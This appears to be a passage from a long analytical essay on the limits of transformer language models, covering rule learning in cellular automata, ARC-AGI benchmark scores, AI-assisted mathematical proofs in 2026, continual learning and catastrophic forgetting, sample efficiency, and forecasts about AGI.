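A single success on the right task would disprove the claim that transformers can only match what they have seen. The task has to be one where resemblance to the training examples leads to the wrong answer. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, built one from a cellular automaton of the same kind as Rule 110, with cells that hold a 0 or a 1. A cell's next value is 1 if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbours hold a 1, and otherwise 0. The rule has eight entries, one for each pattern of three cells. Suppose that the entry for 111 is hidden:

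| Pattern | Next value | Cells that differ from 111 |
|---|---|---|
| 110, 101, 011 | 0 | 1 |
| 100, 010, 001 | 1 | 2 |
| 000 | 0 | 3 |

The correct value for 111 is 1, but all three of its closest neighbours have the value 0. A method that predicts by similarity lets each known pattern vote, and gives closer patterns at least as much weight as distant ones. If w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights at distances 1, 2 and 3, the votes for 1 minus the votes for 0 come to

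3w₂ − 3w₁ − w₃

This can't be positive if the weights never increase with distance, so the vote never favours the right answer. Gray proves similar results for several standard machine learning methods.

A two-layer transformer can nevertheless learn the missing entry. Gray trained it to predict four rows in succession, using its predictions for each row as input for the next. The training program never scored the cells where the hidden pattern occurred, but a wrong prediction in one of them spoiled later rows, including some cells that it did score. The data thus implied the missing entry without showing it, and a separate calculation confirmed that two rows were enough to determine it.

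After 50 passes through the training data, only 8 of 80 runs had learned the hidden entry. Gray then ran 220 passes on the patterns that had failed at first, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded. Accuracy on the hidden entry stayed near zero until accuracy on the visible ones reached about 85 percent, then rose sharply. On a rule with 24 visible and 8 hidden entries, all ten runs succeeded, but none did when the model predicted only one row at a time, so that mistakes had no later effects.

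Gray also tested an encoder–decoder transformer on chains of two operations on whole numbers, training it on 48 of the 49 possible pairs of operations. On the four held-out pairs that Gray analysed in detail, the transformer's accuracy was 28 to 73 percent, compared with 0 to 18 percent for methods based on similarity.

This result is a counterexample to the claim that transformers can't, even in principle, learn a rule when similarity to the training examples suggests the wrong answer. Gray doesn't claim that large language models do this when they train on ordinary text, where the clues are much noisier. The experiment comes from a preprint by a single author at a company, and its main training method differs from the usual one for language models. In Ord's terms, the missing entry counts as extrapolation, because 110 plus 101 minus 100 gives 111, so learning it did not require a new dimension.

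### The ARC-AGI tests

ARC-AGI tests the claim with puzzles that are easy for people and that developers can't see in advance. François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced the first version in 2019 in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The rule might be to fill in every closed shape or slide each object until it hits a wall. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with every cell correct. The tasks require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry.

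Chollet argued that skill at a fixed task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows. On this view, a larger language model stores more patterns and gets better at tasks that resemble them, but scale alone helps little with tasks that have new rules.

ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, has recorded these scores:

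| Test | System | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-3 | 2020 | 0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o | 2024 | 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3, preview version | December 2024 | 75.7% or 87.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 98% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | o3 | 2025 | about 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 77% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
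| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% or 99.9% |

The first two rows fit Chollet's argument, since four years of larger models added only 5 points. The reasoning model o3 then scored 75.7 percent with limited inference compute and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much, so most of its gain over GPT-4o didn't depend on the extra compute. OpenAI had also trained o3 on some of the public example tasks, which may have taught it some common types of rule.

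Chollet accepted that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way earlier GPT models could not. He took this as support for his view, because enlarging GPT-4 could not have produced the same result. He was right about that if scale means more of the same design, since o3's training method was new. Supporters of language models can reply that o3 still wrote its answers one token at a time, as GPT-4 did. GPT-4's limits therefore did not come from a general inability of such models to handle unfamiliar rules.

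ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, uses the same kind of grids, but its rules interact or depend on context. People can still solve the tasks, but o3 scored only about 3 percent. This drop suggests that much of o3's success had been specific to the older, simpler rules. By 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 77 percent. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of that improvement came from larger models, new training methods or practice on similar puzzles, because developers publish little about their training.

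ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small interactive games that come without instructions. The player has to discover what each action does and what counts as winning, and loses points for using many more actions than people need. People can solve all the games. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50 percent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*.

The foundation reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the two September scores come from the same model on the same day. They differ because of the harness, the program that passes the state of the game to the model, returns its actions and manages what stays in the model's input. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models, and 99.9 percent with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing long inputs.

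About 62 of the 99.4 points gained since March appear on the Standard harness, and the other 37 come from switching harness. The 37-point gain applies only to GPT-6 Astra, since a weaker model might gain nothing from the same features. A harness is also part of a system's design, because it is part of how the model is used. The 62 points reflect both scale and new training methods, and the published scores don't show how much each contributed.

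OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra "saturates" the test. ARC Prize treats 62.7 percent as the figure to compare with other models, and says it is not claiming that the model has general intelligence. The lower score is more useful for measuring how much the models themselves improved, and the higher one for measuring what the best available system can do, because people who play an unfamiliar game can keep notes too.

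Even the lower score is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models can't handle new rules. A sceptic can still point out that each new version of ARC-AGI was difficult for models that had done well on the one before, and that scores rose only after developers knew what kind of task to prepare for. Chollet has said that AI will have reached general intelligence when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that standard, progress on one version matters less than how models perform on the next.

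### New proofs in 2026

Someone already knew the answer to every benchmark question, so a critic can suspect that something similar was in the training data. A model can't copy the answer to an open problem in mathematics, because nobody has found it yet. This is why the lack of new results that Ord noted in 2024 mattered. AI systems did produce new results in 2026.

According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), OpenAI published ten results on 1 August on problems that had been stuck for at least a decade. Each came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI put the computing cost for all ten at about $2,000. In September it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow. The solution reportedly took $15 million and 10,000 AI systems (Business Today, *Anthropic's Claude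 AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*). By these figures, it cost about 75,000 times as much as the average August result.

The Navier–Stokes solution also drew on work by people, though how much is in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Their approach built on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started, as Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) explains. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Buckmaster said that OpenAI followed the same route. OpenAI strongly denies accusations that it used unpublished research that mathematicians had shared with its AI tools.

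On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, many of them with Lean proofs. The company warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. A list of successes also doesn't show how many problems the model tried and failed to solve.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which starts from the sum

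ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers, where the sum itself no longer works. The hypothesis says that, apart from the negative even integers, every value of s at which the function is zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread.

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of an ordinary paper. Nobody could check so much code by reading it, but a small program called a kernel can confirm that each step follows from the axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written kernels in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main library of theorems, certified both the statement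 and the proof as correct. They ran several independent checkers, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

A computer can confirm a proof of the wrong statement, so the checkers also compared the theorem with the definition of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib, and the two matched. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT checked all 175,187 files himself and found that the five main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. The proof also covers a related family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, but not every function to which mathematicians have extended the hypothesis.

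No human yet fully understands the proof, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). One team has reportedly compressed it to about 76,000 lines (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*). The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute has not decided how these rules apply to a proof found largely by AI.

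### How much of the work was Claude's?

Alpöge, an expert in number theory, worked with an internal version of Claude for about six weeks. By his account, he steered the project toward a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives one example. The argument uses a chain of operations called theta lifts, and Claude suggested how long the chain should be. Alpöge also wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. We can't tell from his account whether Claude would have found the proof with a less expert partner, or with none.

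In an earlier attempt, Claude could not resolve the Riemann hypothesis as asked, but it found a new result on the zeros of the zeta function, which Anthropic described in August. Two of the company's mathematicians, including Alpöge, then examined the work. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic said at the time that it did not expect Claude's methods to lead to a proof. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* recalls that as late as October, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, suggested that people and AI might prove the hypothesis by 2050.

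People can also make progress on the problem without AI. Alessandro Masullo released an incomplete 900-page draft of a separate proof on the same day, after nearly 12 years of work. His former doctoral adviser, Brian Conrad, considers it credible. Conrad also criticised Alpöge for releasing a proof he did not fully understand, according to *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026).

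### Whether a proof can be mere recombination

Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, gives some support to the idea that AI recombines existing ideas. OpenAI's October results included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that the zeros stay at least a fixed distance from the line where the real part is 1. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Keating says this proof uses many things that people had toyed with but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. His first impression of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself was that it uses something "completely different". Mathematicians will need months to find out whether it contains new concepts.

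Even if every ingredient turns out to be familiar, the critics' earlier claim that language models would never do original work because they only recombine looks doubtful. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* recalls Tao saying in March that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Finding such a connection is recombination, and people count it among the highest achievements in the subject, so recombination may not limit language models much.

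Alpöge may have supplied the original part of the work by choosing the approach, with Claude supplying only the technique. But that accounts less well for the steps in which Claude went beyond what Alpöge knew, or for the hundreds of other results that companies have published since August. A narrower objection remains, that language models may not yet invent concepts that open a new field, as non-Euclidean geometry did. No one has shown that they can't, and the new proofs are too recent and too little understood for anyone to tell whether the models already have.

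### Where no program can check the answer

Mathematics may also be an unusually favourable case. Ord's discussion of evolution helps to explain why. Producing something new requires a way to reach unfamiliar possibilities and a way to judge which of them are good. In evolution, mutations can in principle lead to any sequence of DNA, and the environment eliminates the designs that don't work. Similarly, a language model can generate many strange arguments, and Lean can check them as reliably as familiar ones.

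In most other fields, a developer has to judge a new idea by asking people or by training a model on examples that people liked. Ord points out that quality is hardest to assess far from known examples. A bad original idea can therefore look much like a good one, and a model trained on such judgments may learn to stay close to what people already approve of. This would make hyperpolation harder to train even if the architecture allowed it.

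There is some evidence that models are weaker at tasks whose results can't be checked automatically. METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, and reasoning training brought little improvement in personal writing. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. But success at these tasks is also harder to establish. If a model proposed an important new idea in history or political strategy, experts might argue about it for years, so the shortage of agreed examples is weak evidence that models can't produce such ideas.

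Part of mathematics has the same problem. People posed the famous questions that AI systems answered in 2026, and a person still has to check whether a formal statement expresses the intended question. Lean can check whether a theorem follows from its definitions, but not whether the definitions are worth having. Mathematicians usually find that out by using them, which can take decades.

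## Learning from experience after training

Continual learning means lasting improvement from experience gained after the main training, without losing earlier skills. A mathematician who spent six weeks on the Riemann hypothesis, as Claude did, would become a better mathematician, but a language model's weights normally stay the same during such work. Some researchers think continual learning needs a change in design, while others expect longer inputs, better notes and frequent retraining to close the gap gradually.

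### Three abilities under one name

Discussions of continual learning often run together changing the weights after release, learning from few examples, and keeping old skills while adding new ones. A system can have one of these without the others:

| System | Weights change after release | Learns from few examples | Keeps old skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model with examples in its input | No | Often | Yes |
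| Model trained further on new material only | Yes | Seldom | Often not |
| Model retrained on old and new material | Yes | Seldom | Mostly |
| Experienced employee | Yes, in the brain | Often | Mostly |

The blog post *Continual Learning* also distinguishes storing an experience from learning from it. A home robot that records which plants it watered last week has stored facts. It has learned from the experience if it gets better at judging when a plant needs water.

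Developers keep a released model's weights fixed partly by choice. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that if every user's feedback changed the model, malicious users could make it racist, and well-meaning ones might make it forget its original training.

### Catastrophic forgetting

A network that trains on something new can lose its old skills suddenly and almost completely. Researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago and call it catastrophic forgetting. A network with two weights, whose output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, is enough to show how it happens. In task A the input is (1, 1) and the right answer is 2. In task B the input is (1, 0) and the right answer is 3.

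| Stage | w₁ | w₂ | Answer on A | Answer on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on A | 1 | 1 | **2** | 1 |
| After further training on B alone | 3 | 1 | 4 | **3** |
| After training on A and B together | 3 | −1 | **2** | **3** |

Both tasks use w₁. Training on B alone measures only the error on B, so it raises w₁ until the output for B is correct. This makes the results on A worse, but the training data has no examples of A that would reveal it. The same thing happens in a language model across billions of weights, and many of those weights affect a large number of tasks.

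The last row shows that the network had enough parameters for both tasks. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2025) makes this point about real networks, which typically do well on two tasks when trained on both together, even if they forget one when trained on one after the other. So a shortage of parameters usually doesn't cause the forgetting, and adding more may not fix it. Transformer mentions some evidence that larger language models may even forget more.

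Mixing old examples in with the new ones helps, but the developer then has to pay for training on the old ones again. A cheaper remedy is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition. If W is a square table of weights with d rows, LoRA uses

W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. With d = 8,000 and r = 16, the addition has 256,000 adjustable numbers and the table it modifies has 64 million. Removing the addition restores the old model exactly. But LoRA suits small updates better than large new skills. Brains seem to divide the work differently. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly in patterns that overlap little, and the neocortex changes slowly.

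### Can a model learn to learn by imitation?

Pretraining teaches a model to imitate text by people, and people learn. Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, argues that the model doesn't become a learner in the process. His example is a program that taught itself Atari games by trial and error:

1. The program has one rule for choosing its next move and another for changing its weights afterwards. It improves because of the rule that changes the weights.
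2. Suppose a transformer trains on a record of the program's moves, from its first random attempts to expert play. Its developers then freeze its weights.
3. To keep improving as the program did, the transformer would have to work out the effect of millions of weight changes, using only the temporary values inside its own fixed network.
4. Each change builds on earlier ones. A transformer may be able to imitate a few of them, but not millions.
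5. The only practical way to get the result is to run the learning rule itself, and that is no longer imitation.

Byrnes accepts that an imitator with unlimited computing power could search all possible programs until it found the learning rule. He thinks a real transformer can't represent such a rule, so more data would not help. If he is right, this is a design limit, but he supports the fourth step with intuition and examples, not a proof.

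In one example, Byrnes imagines a model trained on text that contains no linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, and then given several textbooks on the subject in its input. He predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books. To understand an eigenvector, a reader must already understand matrices and how to multiply them. A student builds up these ideas over weeks as her brain changes, but the model processes every sentence with the same weights and a fixed amount of computation per token.

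A commenter replied that the model could write explanations for itself. Once it had worked out what a matrix is, it could put the idea in words that its lower layers could use when processing the text later. The values that the network stores for earlier tokens would then replace updated weights, and reinforcement learning could reward the model for writing useful explanations. Byrnes answered that such notes are just another textbook, so if no textbook could explain eigenvectors to this model in one pass, its own notes couldn't either.

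The theorems about chain of thought don't settle this, because in those proofs the weights already contain the rule for each step, while the model in Byrnes's example lacks the ideas it would need to write a good step. Byrnes says nobody has run the experiment. It would be expensive because it requires pretraining a capable model from scratch on filtered text.

Another commenter objected that ten years ago the same argument would have seemed to rule out models working on an unfamiliar program for eight hours, which they now do. Byrnes replied that this isn't learning, because a person who had read two billion lines of code could do such tasks by combining familiar ideas. His reply is reasonable, but it makes his claim harder to test, since success on any task that resembles the training data no longer counts against it.

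He does not conclude that language models can't reach superhuman intelligence. If developers add a program that collects new experience and keeps training the model on it, the system might well learn continually. The learning would come from the added program, which is a change of design.

### Learning on the job

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that developers can't automate even one job by building in a fixed set of skills, because every job contains many small tasks that change from day to day. A biologist told him that part of her job is deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher who was present said it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel answers that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that the biologist's next small task would need another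 training set, whereas she can learn the distinction from a colleague's explanation.

Patel also cites AI companies' spending on practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argues that this training would be pointless if models could soon pick up such skills at work.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic disputed this in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, from February 2026. He said the purpose of practice environments is to give a model enough varied practice that it generalises to other tasks. GPT-1 trained on a narrow range of text and generalised poorly, while GPT-2 trained on a broad sample of the internet and generalised much better. Patel concedes that it's efficient to train a model to use a browser once, so that every copy has the skill. The spending on practice environments is therefore weak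 evidence about whether models can learn on the job. The macrophage example is stronger evidence, though it assumes that a model can't learn from the colleague's explanation and remember it.

Patel doesn't expect a single breakthrough. He thinks continual learning will improve gradually, as in-context learning has since GPT-3.

### Agents that never stop learning

Rich Sutton and his co-founder and former student Khurram Javed object to the idea of a separate training stage. Sutton says in an interview with Sequoia Capital that the term "continual learning" used to be unnecessary, because nobody would have called anything else learning.

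Their reasoning starts from what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. Whatever an agent knows is therefore an approximation. An approximation that suits one situation will be poor in another, and the agent's situation keeps changing, so the agent has to keep adjusting for as long as it acts. They also consider training on synthetic data "a big mistake" because a simulator leaves out most of the world.

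The hypothesis is plausible, but it doesn't show how often an agent needs to adjust. If tax rules change once a year, a model that its developers retrain every few months loses little by staying fixed in between. But an opponent in a negotiation may change strategy within an afternoon. The objection to synthetic data seems too strong for mathematics, where a proof checker can represent everything that matters to the task.

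Sutton and Javed call catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind their continual backprop algorithm, a claim that still needs independent tests. Their goal is a system with a trillion parameters that keeps learning, remains coherent and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

### Long inputs, notes and retraining

Patel fairly presents the opposing view in a later essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. Developers pay for training once and spread the cost over billions of conversations, so it may not matter how wasteful training is. Users care how well a model learns within a session, and that has been improving. If an employee needs six months to become useful, perhaps a model could hold six months of experience in its context window.

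Amodei defends much of this view. He compares in-context learning to human learning on the job, but calls it "a little weaker and a little short term". A million tokens can correspond to days or weeks of reading. He contrasts a programmer who needs six months to understand a large program with a model that reads the whole program into its input. He says users of Anthropic's coding tool rarely complain that the model hasn't worked at their company for a year.

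Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code contains most of what a newcomer needs to know. His video editors learn his taste and his audience's preferences over months, and no file contains all of that. The complaint from Glean's co-founder about agents that behave like people on their first day also suggests that access to a company's documents isn't always enough.

Keeping six months of an employee's experience in a context window would take a lot of memory. Suppose the employee reads and hears 30,000 words a day. Over 125 working days, that makes 3.75 million words, or about 5 million tokens. Transformer reports context windows of one to two million tokens, so the words alone may soon fit. But a model has to store internal values for every token it has read. In an invented but realistic case, with 2,000 two-byte numbers per token in each of 80 layers, 5 million tokens take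 up 1.6 terabytes. The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take up 0.14 terabytes, and all users share them, while each user would need a separate store of experience.

Amodei calls this an engineering problem. When Patel mentioned that models get worse as their inputs grow, Amodei answered that this may happen when developers train models on shorter inputs than they later let users enter. Patel counters in his essay that a store of lessons can't scale if it grows with every lesson. He thinks models have to store what they learn in their weights, where compression also helps them generalise.

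Written notes require far fewer resources. thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, bets that Claude Opus 4.6 could learn to do most of a video editor's tasks if it kept copious notes and received as much human attention over six months as a new editor would. *Prosaic Continual Learning* suggests training models to keep good notes by rewarding them when their notes help on later tasks and penalising long notes, so that the notes don't outgrow the context window. The author hasn't tested the idea.

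Byrnes accepts that notes preserve information but doubts that they can provide understanding. He imagines giving an adult from 30,000 BC a database of facts about lasers and asking them to design a cheaper laser distance sensor. Each entry would contain terms that the person doesn't know. Today's models, by contrast, already understand almost every field that people have written about. If most jobs require facts about a workplace and few require wholly new concepts, notes may cover much of what a model needs to learn on the job.

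Retraining can put new skills into the weights. A commenter on Patel's December essay suggests that many copies of a model could learn a skill faster than a person by pooling their experience. If a model needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person, 10,000 copies gathering it at the same time would learn the skill ten times as fast as one person. The group could also identify skills it lacks and build environments to practice them. The commenter concedes that this fails for a skill such as winning a war, because the copies can't each be sent to fight a different war.

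All of these substitutes would work poorly for a skill that only one workplace needs, that is hard to put into words and that takes months to build up. Such a skill is hard to record in notes, and one workplace produces too little data for ordinary retraining. It is unclear how much of the economy depends on such skills. Amodei thinks the existing methods may be enough for most of what he expects from AI, even if they leave some gaps.

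### How much experience people need

Sample efficiency is how few examples or attempts a learner needs to acquire a skill. Patel says models during training are a millionth as sample efficient as people. The figure depends heavily on what counts as human experience.

Measured by word count, people learn from far less data than language models do. A person who reads and hears 30,000 words a day meets about 220 million by the age of 20. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or roughly a trillion words, which is almost 5,000 times as many. Patel's ratio of a million would require training on nearly 300 trillion tokens. His figure may be right for particular skills, but the word counts support a smaller one.

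People take in more data than language models do if sensory input is counted. If the eyes send the brain a million bytes a second for 16 hours a day, they send about 420 terabytes over 20 years, about 70 times as much as the roughly 6 terabytes of text used to train Chinchilla. However, much of what people see is repetitive, and people who are blind from birth learn to speak and reason without it, so the byte count overstates how much useful information a child receives.

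Amodei suggests that pretraining lies somewhere between evolution and human learning, because a model, unlike a baby, starts from random weights. Over 10,000 generations, a line of ancestors who each met 220 million words would have met about 2 trillion, about twice as many as Chinchilla was trained on. But children inherit a genome, not the words their ancestors heard. The genome has about 3 billion letters and can hold at most 0.75 gigabytes, while Chinchilla's weights take up about 140 gigabytes. Evolution may have supplied a good learning rule and useful starting connections, but it can't have supplied anything like a trained language model. On this evidence, people's advantage comes at least partly from a better way of learning.

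Much of the gap disappears if only learning within a session counts. The 2026 ARC-AGI scores show that leading models can often work out a new rule after seeing a few examples or playing briefly. But these tasks are short, so the scores don't show how efficiently a model would learn over six months in a job.

A company that wants help with a familiar kind of task benefits most from a model that learns efficiently within a session, but efficiency during training matters when a skill has to be trained into the weights and few examples of it exist.

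### Skills that are cheap to practise

Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the result, but Patel adds another condition, which he calls grindability. A developer must be able to run many attempts in parallel, from the same starting point, in a simulator that behaves the same way each time.

Patel compares programming with computer use, in which a model operates ordinary software through the screen. Success in both is often easy to check, by running tests on the program or by seeing whether the right item is in the shopping basket. A developer can have a thousand agents practise adding a missing feature to identical copies of a program, but can't have them practise buying things on Amazon, because the company would detect and block them. Developers have to build imitation websites instead, which takes a lot of work. He thinks this helps to explain why computer use has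 improved more slowly than programming.

The comparison fits Patel's explanation, but other causes could also account for it. He notes that models see far less high-quality visual material in pretraining, and that video fills the context window quickly. Progress has not been slow in absolute terms, either. Amodei, quoting from memory, said that scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use, rose from about 15 percent to between 65 and 70 percent in 15 months. Patel expects a further jump once AI can build accurate copies of common applications. If models trained on such copies improved quickly without better visual data or longer inputs, that would be good evidence for his view.

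The condition matters more for skills that nobody can simulate. Suppose a model needs 100,000 attempts to learn something, and a developer can run 1,000 at once. If each attempt takes 10 minutes, the practice takes about 17 hours. If each attempt takes two years, as founding a business might, the practice takes 200 years. The model would also need 1,000 similar markets to practise in, and its actions would change each of them. A person may become good at business after a few attempts.

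In such fields the resource requirement R is too large to meet by practice alone, even though nothing in the architecture prevents a model from learning the skill. Developers hope that practice on tasks they can simulate will carry over. Amodei says that it already does to a substantial degree. Patel doubts this, pointing to Amodei's remark that training on short inputs may not prepare a model for long ones. He asks why practice should carry over from office tasks to founding a business if it doesn't carry over even from short inputs to long ones. He admits that he may be reading too much into the remark.

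### A score of zero

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how close AI had come to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as matching the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. They used a theory of human intelligence to choose ten abilities to test, each worth 10 percent of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. GPT-5 got all ten points for mathematics, but both models got zero for long-term memory storage.

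The tasks for that ability include recalling the name of a person met the day before, summarising the end of a draft novel from an earlier session and formatting a balance sheet by a standard discussed that week. Commercial products with a search tool or a file of notes can do some of this. Hendrycks and colleagues call long inputs and retrieval "capability contortions", which use a strong ability to make up for a missing one. They accept that both help, but say that long inputs take a lot of computation and fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context.

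The score of zero therefore depends on what counts as part of the system, just as a multiplication score depends on whether a calculator counts. The tests also measure storage more than learning, since a model with a reliable file of notes could pass many of them without getting any better at its work.

The blog post *Continual Learning* concludes from the two zeros that nobody can predict when AGI will arrive, because there is no trend to extrapolate. These scores show no trend, but a zero on a coarse test doesn't rule out progress. Small models also scored zero on arithmetic while their predictions were improving. A finer test might measure how much a correction in one session reduces errors in the next.

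Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, reviewed each gap in GPT-5's scores and expected ordinary engineering to close all of them except continual learning. They thought that would need a breakthrough, but that one on the scale of the first reasoning model would probably be enough, rather than one as large as the transformer. Khoja, who also worked on the definition, gave a 50 percent chance of a score above 95 by the end of 2028. Even with full marks on everything else, a system would need at least half the points for memory storage to reach that score. In August 2026 the project's website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so it doesn't show whether newer models score above zero on memory storage.

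### New methods and the predictions for 2026

Several recent methods are meant to store what a model reads in its weights. Google's Titans design, from December 2024, adds to a frozen main model a small memory network whose weights change as the system runs, whenever the input is surprising. In February 2026, Sakana presented Doc-to-LoRA, which trains a separate network to read a document and immediately produce a LoRA addition to the language model's weights, without the usual further training.

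These methods weaken the claim that a model can't store what it learns during a session in its weights. *Are we in a continual learning overhang* argues that they may bring continual learning closer than people assume. But putting one document into the weights falls far short of building up a skill over thousands of lessons. Byrnes doesn't count Doc-to-LoRA as real continual learning because he wants to see new knowledge build on earlier new knowledge indefinitely.

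In August 2025, Amodei said there was some evidence that continual learning was less difficult than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI disagreed that it needed a separate solution, because he expected larger systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. In February 2026, Amodei said there was a "good chance" of a solution within one or two years, that is, by early 2028. Patel expected companies to release something under the name of continual learning in 2026, but thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

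The deadline for Douglas's prediction is the end of 2026. In the essay he wrote after interviewing Amodei, Patel still called learning on the job the next big breakthrough, and Sutton and Javed have built a company around the problem. Their views don't prove that the problem is unsolved, and there is no agreed test for a "satisfying" solution. In a fair test, an agent might do the same job for six months, using notes, long inputs or weight updates as its developers wish. Examiners would then compare its work with that of a fresh copy of the same model and check whether it could still do everything it could do at the start.

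## What the distinction means for forecasts

People who expect AGI to take a long time often point to continual learning, or to some other missing ability, and argue roughly as follows:

1. AGI needs a certain capability X.
2. X needs a change of design.
3. Such changes are rare, and nobody can schedule them.
4. Therefore AGI is far off.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if every premise is true, because a rare event that nobody can schedule may still happen next year. A forecaster needs to estimate how often such changes happen before concluding that the next one is far off. The premises are also open to dispute.

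### Does AGI need the missing capability?

Whether AGI needs a change in design depends partly on how someone defines AGI. Under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, a system that can't store memories falls short, however good it is at everything else. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but could attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Joscha Bach, who helped found AGI as a field of study, thinks a truly intelligent system would not have to read the entire internet, so a model could do every office job and still not meet his standard.

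A forecaster who cares about economic effects can avoid the definition and ask what AI will do to particular kinds of work. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), argues that today's AI abilities would transform much office work if they became cheap enough. It estimates that better chips and algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed task at least fourfold a year. If both trends continued for ten years, the cost would fall about a million-fold, so a task that takes $1 billion of computing today would take just under $1,000. This wouldn't require any new capability.

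### Who thinks the design has to change?

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is among the best-known people who hold that view. "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs," he said before leaving the company, as Transformer reports. His alternative, JEPA, learns to predict an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every word or pixel. A robot using one version moved unfamiliar objects on command. LeCun's start-up, AMI Labs, wants to extend this to systems that predict the results of their own actions, but for now such prediction works only on fairly short, specific tasks.

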